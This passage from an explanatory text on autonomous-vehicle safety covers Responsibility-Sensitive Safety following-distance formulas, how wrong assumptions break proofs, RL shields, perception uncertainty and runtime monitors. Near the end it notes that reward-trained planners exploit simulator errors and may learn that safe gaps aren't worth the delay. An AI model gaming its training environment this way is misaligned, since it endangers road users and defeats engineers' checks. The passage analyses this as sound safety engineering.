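A car can hit something on the road even when its planner follows every rule in its model. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues say the biggest barrier to certifying autonomous systems is ensuring that engineers' assumptions match the formal model. A camera or a person may supply a false label, as the remote assistant in Austin did. Other drivers may do something the model rules out, the car may brake less well than its equations predict, or something may happen that nobody modelled. The size of these errors is easiest to see when a guarantee states its assumptions as numbers.

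### A provably safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a guarantee of this kind. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They wanted an alternative to proving safety by test driving. They estimated that it would take 30 billion miles of driving to show a rate of less than one death per billion hours.

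RSS starts from five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see far, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. It then expresses these rules as conditions on distances and speeds.

For the rule about hitting someone from behind, they consider the worst case they regard as reasonable. The car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes some time to respond, accelerates during that time, and then brakes only moderately. The minimum safe gap is

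d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b is the least braking it will then apply, and B is the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 metres during the response time and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 21²/8, or about 55.1 metres, to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

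Comparing the stopping points is enough because the front car brakes harder. If the two cars ever have the same speed, the front car is slower from then on, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at either the start or the end.

The car doesn't have to brake until the gap falls to the safe distance. It then has to respond within ρ, brake at b or more while the gap remains too small, and stay still if it has stopped. A rear-end collision could happen only after the gap becomes unsafe, and the response prevents it from that moment. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe, so it covers a trip of any length.

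When several cars are nearby, the planner computes an acceleration limit for each and applies the strictest. This works because the limits are all upper bounds. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, that requirement could conflict with the limit set for the car in front, and the planner would have to consider all the vehicles together.

### When an assumption is wrong

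The table shows the gap the rear car would need if one of these assumptions were wrong. In every row, the actual gap is 40.4 metres.

| What actually happens | Gap needed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is as assumed | 40.4 m | None |
| The front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | 5.0 m |
| Both cars brake 25% less hard on a wet road | 50.4 m | 10.0 m |
| The rear car takes 1 s to respond | 56.5 m | 16.1 m |
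| The rear car brakes at only 3 m/s² | 58.8 m | 18.4 m |
| The front car stops instantly | 65.4 m | 25.0 m |

If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 metres instead of 25, and the rear car hits it at about 6.3 m/s, or 23 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails in this case and that the rear car can't know how good the other car's brakes are. Assuming a larger B makes the proof apply more often but lengthens every gap. In the extreme case, the car must treat every moving vehicle as stationary, which would prevent normal traffic flow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values.

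A false assumption doesn't always lead to a crash, because the calculation takes the worst case at every step. Here the rear car would avoid the collision by braking at 4.4 m/s² instead of 4, which almost any car can do on a dry road.

Other proofs make stronger assumptions about traffic. Mehdipour and colleagues note that some assume the car in front keeps a constant speed, and that an early computer-checked proof of vehicle following assumed every vehicle was automated. Such proofs may not hold among human drivers.

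Errors in the model of the car itself are easier to reduce, because engineers can measure the car. Researchers have used simple models that allow a range of motions instead of predicting a single one, and have shown that these can cover the behaviour of real vehicles. For example, if a car's recorded braking varied between 4.6 and 5.3 m/s², the model would allow every value in that range, and the proof would have to hold for the weakest braking. Engineers must measure the range in the conditions in which the car will drive, since tests on dry roads don't show how well it brakes on ice.

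If the sensors report the front car's speed as 20 m/s when it is 19, the planner's safe gap is 2.4 metres too short. If they miss the car altogether, the planner computes no gap for it, so the proof does not rule out hitting it.

A proof can omit a situation, such as a stationary car hidden behind a van. The van, which is 5 metres long, changes lane when its front is 10 metres from the stationary car. If the self-driving car is 40.4 metres behind the van, it is then 55.4 metres from the stationary car. It needs 65.4 metres to stop under the assumptions above, so it may crash even though it kept the correct distance from the van. In the two remedies that Mehdipour and colleagues describe, the car either detects vehicles further ahead or assumes that something stationary is hidden there. RSS has a rule about limited visibility, but its formula for following another car does not include that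 rule.

### What RSS promises

RSS guarantees that a car will never cause a crash, as long as the model's assumptions hold. The car can still be in a crash, because a car boxed in by others on a motorway can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that there would be no crashes if every road user followed the rules and the assumptions held. In *Vision Zero* (2019), Mobileye extends the approach to systems that brake for human drivers, again with a guarantee that requires everyone to comply.

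The approach has been influential. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) accepts its central premise that no car can ensure absolute safety by its own behaviour. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, notes that people working on technical standards often advocate the approach, particularly for IEEE 2846.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) criticises RSS for describing motion with equations but not writing its rules in a formal logic, so nobody can derive their logical consequences. Hasuo adds that each kind of situation needs its own rule and proof, that there are a huge number of situations, and that handwritten proofs can contain mistakes. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) answers part of this criticism with a computer-checked proof of the rules for distance along the road, though a correct proof does not determine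 the choice of B.

The emphasis on blame also suits manufacturers. Hasuo describes unclear liability as a major obstacle to the business, and a company that can show its car followed the rules has a strong defence. Passengers also care about crashes that are someone else's fault. The fifth rule partly protects them, because it requires the car to avoid any crash it safely can. Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* page gives the example of a car that veers into the next lane, breaking lane rules, because an object suddenly appears in its path.

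### Why models leave so much out

Engineers could include more details of the road in their models, but each added detail multiplies the number of states. This happened with the planner on the three-lane road, and it also happens with shields.

In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues computed shields for a car on a simulated highway. The shields had to keep the car at least 20 metres from other vehicles, with no risk of it coming closer allowed.

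| Lanes | Car's speed | Shield entries | Nodes in an equivalent decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fixed | 358 | 7 |
| 2 | Changeable | 3,553 | 113 |
| 3 | Fixed | 8,355 | 18 |
| 3 | Changeable | 232,216 | 555 |

The smallest shield took 0.1 seconds to compute on a laptop and the largest took 50 seconds. That is quick enough for work done before the car drives, but with changeable speed, adding a third lane made the shield 65 times larger. If a fourth lane multiplied the size by 65 again, the shield would have about 15 million entries, and the model would still not include pedestrians, junctions or school buses.

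The 20-metre rule also shows how much a guarantee depends on the model. The car drove at 20 to 29 m/s. With the values used above, RSS requires 40.4 metres between two cars at 20 m/s and about 75 metres at 29 m/s. The shield may well be correct for the simulated highway, but on a real highway, a car following at 20 metres would rely on the car in front braking gently to avoid a collision.

A shield's guarantee may also fail on the road if its reduced model omits a fact that matters, such as ice. Omitting a harmless fact may make the shield stricter than necessary. Suppose a delivery robot takes a risky short cut only with urgent parcels, which are rare enough to keep its overall risk within the limit. A shield whose model doesn't include urgency can't verify this, so it may have to block a safe planner.

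Decision trees make the shield easier to inspect. Rieder and colleagues replace the largest table with a 57-node tree that sorts situations by danger and smaller trees, averaging 45 nodes, that show which actions are safe. An engineer reading them might notice that friction or hidden vehicles are missing from the model. The researchers haven't yet tested how well people understand the trees, and the software still has to compute the full shield before it can build them.

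Theorem proving avoids listing the states, and a single proof can cover any number of vehicles. But most theorem provers need human help, so they usually can't check a new situation while the car is driving. Azaiez and colleagues found theorem proving in only 18 of the 181 papers they surveyed, although its use has grown in recent years, perhaps because of the limits of model checking.

### Shields for uncertain probabilities

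A shield can allow for errors in a model's probabilities. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) try every action many times in a simulator and compute a confidence interval for the probability of each outcome. They then build a shield that keeps the risk within the limit even under the worst probabilities in those intervals.

In the bus model, suppose that buses with their signals off are observed for 100 steps, and the signals come on in 2 of them. The 95 per cent interval for the true probability is 0.2 to 7.0 per cent, so a shield with a 5 per cent limit has to block overtaking. If the signals come on in 20 of 1,000 steps, the interval narrows to 1.2 to 3.1 per cent, and the shield can allow overtaking. The best single estimate is 2 per cent in both cases, so a shield that relied on it would allow overtaking after 100 observations.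 A model with many probabilities needs wider intervals, because every interval must contain its true value at the same time.

The shield also keeps a risk budget for the whole mission, so small permitted risks can't add up as they did on the wet patches. With a budget of 1 per cent, one quick crossing uses all of it, and the robot has to cross all the later patches slowly.

The researchers tested the shields on a media-streaming task, a grid world and a version of the game Pacman, using between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state and an overall confidence of 95 per cent. Their shields met the required safety probability, while shields based on single estimates often failed to when there were few samples. With too little data, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. With more data, the planners earned almost as much reward as those whose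 shields used the true probabilities. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, too few to confirm that a risk is small, so the proof is stronger evidence than the measured rates.

The guarantee covers sampling error but not differences between the simulator and the street. If signals come on more often near one school than where the observers collected their data, the true probability there may lie outside the interval. The intervals also can't rule out an event that never occurred in the samples. To rule one out, the engineer has to assume that every possible event has at least some minimum probability, as in the learning guarantees for endless patrols.

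### Allowing for errors in perception

All these shields assume the planner knows which state it is in. A partially observable MDP drops this assumption by adding the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The planner keeps a probability of being in each state and updates it after every reading. Steven Carr and colleagues published shields for such models in 2023.

Suppose half of all stopped buses have their signals on, and the camera is wrong 1 per cent of the time, whether the signals are on or off. After one reading of "off", there is still a 1 per cent chance that the signals are on. After a second, independent reading of "off", the chance falls to about 0.01 per cent. The calculation can also include a human assistant's answer as another reading with its own error rate.

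The chance never reaches zero, so a shield that permits no risk would never let the car pass a bus it had seen. The readings must also be independent. If sunlight on the lens caused the first error, it will probably cause a second, so looking again won't help much.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim that 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to show that sensing errors cause less than one death per billion hours, provided at least two independent subsystems can detect each object. Suppose each subsystem has a dangerous failure in one hour out of 30,000. Engineers could confirm this rate with about 90,000 hours of data, and if the failures were independent, both subsystems would fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. But if just 1 per cent of one subsystem's failures coincided with a failure of the other, for example in fog, both would fail together about once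 in 3 million hours. Ruling this out would take far more than 100,000 hours of data.

Some temporal logics can express such uncertainty directly. Mehdipour and colleagues describe one in which a formula can require a condition to hold with a given probability. If the error in a measured distance follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, a car that must be 99.9 per cent sure of a 40.4-metre gap needs a measured gap of 41.9 metres. Another logic can express requirements on the perception system itself, for example that once it identifies an object as a cyclist, it continues to do so for the next five frames. Extra distance compensates for small measurement errors, but it doesn't help if the system never detects the cyclist.

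### Monitoring the assumptions

Once engineers have written down an assumption, they can have the car check it while driving. A monitor for the RSS example would measure how hard the car in front is braking and raise an alarm above 8 m/s². If that car brakes at 10 m/s², as in the example, the collision comes about 4.2 seconds after it starts to brake. Even if the alarm comes only when the front car has stopped, two seconds in, the rear car can still avoid the crash by increasing its braking from 4 to 4.9 m/s².

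The computer-checked version of RSS in *Slow Down, Move Over* includes such monitors. The researchers derive them from the formal model, use them to measure how closely simulated cars follow it, and report any mismatch so engineers can correct the model. They also translate the model into Python in a way that preserves the safety proof, which removes one possible source of error between the proof and the software.

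Azaiez and colleagues found run-time checking in 24 of the 181 papers, with a marked increase since 2013. An alarm is useful only if the car can still respond safely. A monitor may detect that the road is icier than assumed when the car is already too close to stop. A monitor also depends on sensors, so it can't detect a missed pedestrian unless it uses different evidence from the planner's. It can check only assumptions someone has written down.

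Because some situations have not been modelled, Hasuo proposes applying rules wherever they exist. A simple controller with a proof takes over when a rule is about to be broken, and the ordinary planner stays in control where there is no rule. Researchers can add rules without invalidating the existing proofs. This is a sensible way to build a car, but it gives no guarantee for the whole trip, since nobody knows how much of the remaining danger lies outside the rules.

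### The same test for a trained planner

A planner trained by reward maximisation in a simulator also depends on a model, the simulator itself. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that proving a simulator realistic is as hard as proving the planner safe. Suppose a simulator predicts one planner's crash rate to within one crash per billion hours. Engineers then train a new planner that, once in 100 million hours, makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not reproduce that confusion, because the old planner never made the manoeuvre. It would then miss ten crashes per billion hours, ten times the margin of error established for the old planner.

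Reward training makes this problem worse because it searches for whatever earns a high return in the simulator, including behaviour whose effects the simulator gets wrong. Engineers respond by varying the simulation. Gigaflow includes drivers who brake for no reason, and the researchers in Tartu needed to vary the vehicle's dynamics in training. This resembles the ranges in a robust shield, except that the planner learns to do well on average over the variations, not in the worst case. If few simulated cars brake at 10 m/s², the planner may learn that keeping enough distance for them isn't worth the delay.

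Manganaris and colleagues note that learned robot policies generalise poorly to situations unlike their training. A trained planner may still cope with a situation its designers never considered, and a formal proof gives no guarantee there either. But engineers can check less about a trained planner. If it follows another car at 35 metres, the network contains no explicit assumption about how hard that car might brake. Engineers can read the range of braking used in training from the simulator's settings and have the car report anything outside it, but they have no proof that the planner is safe within that range.

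RSS does not depend on how a planner works, so engineers can use it to check a trained planner. With the values above, the check rejects a gap of 35 metres at 20 m/s if the planner proposes one. A monitor can also detect when a car ahead brakes harder than 8 m/s².
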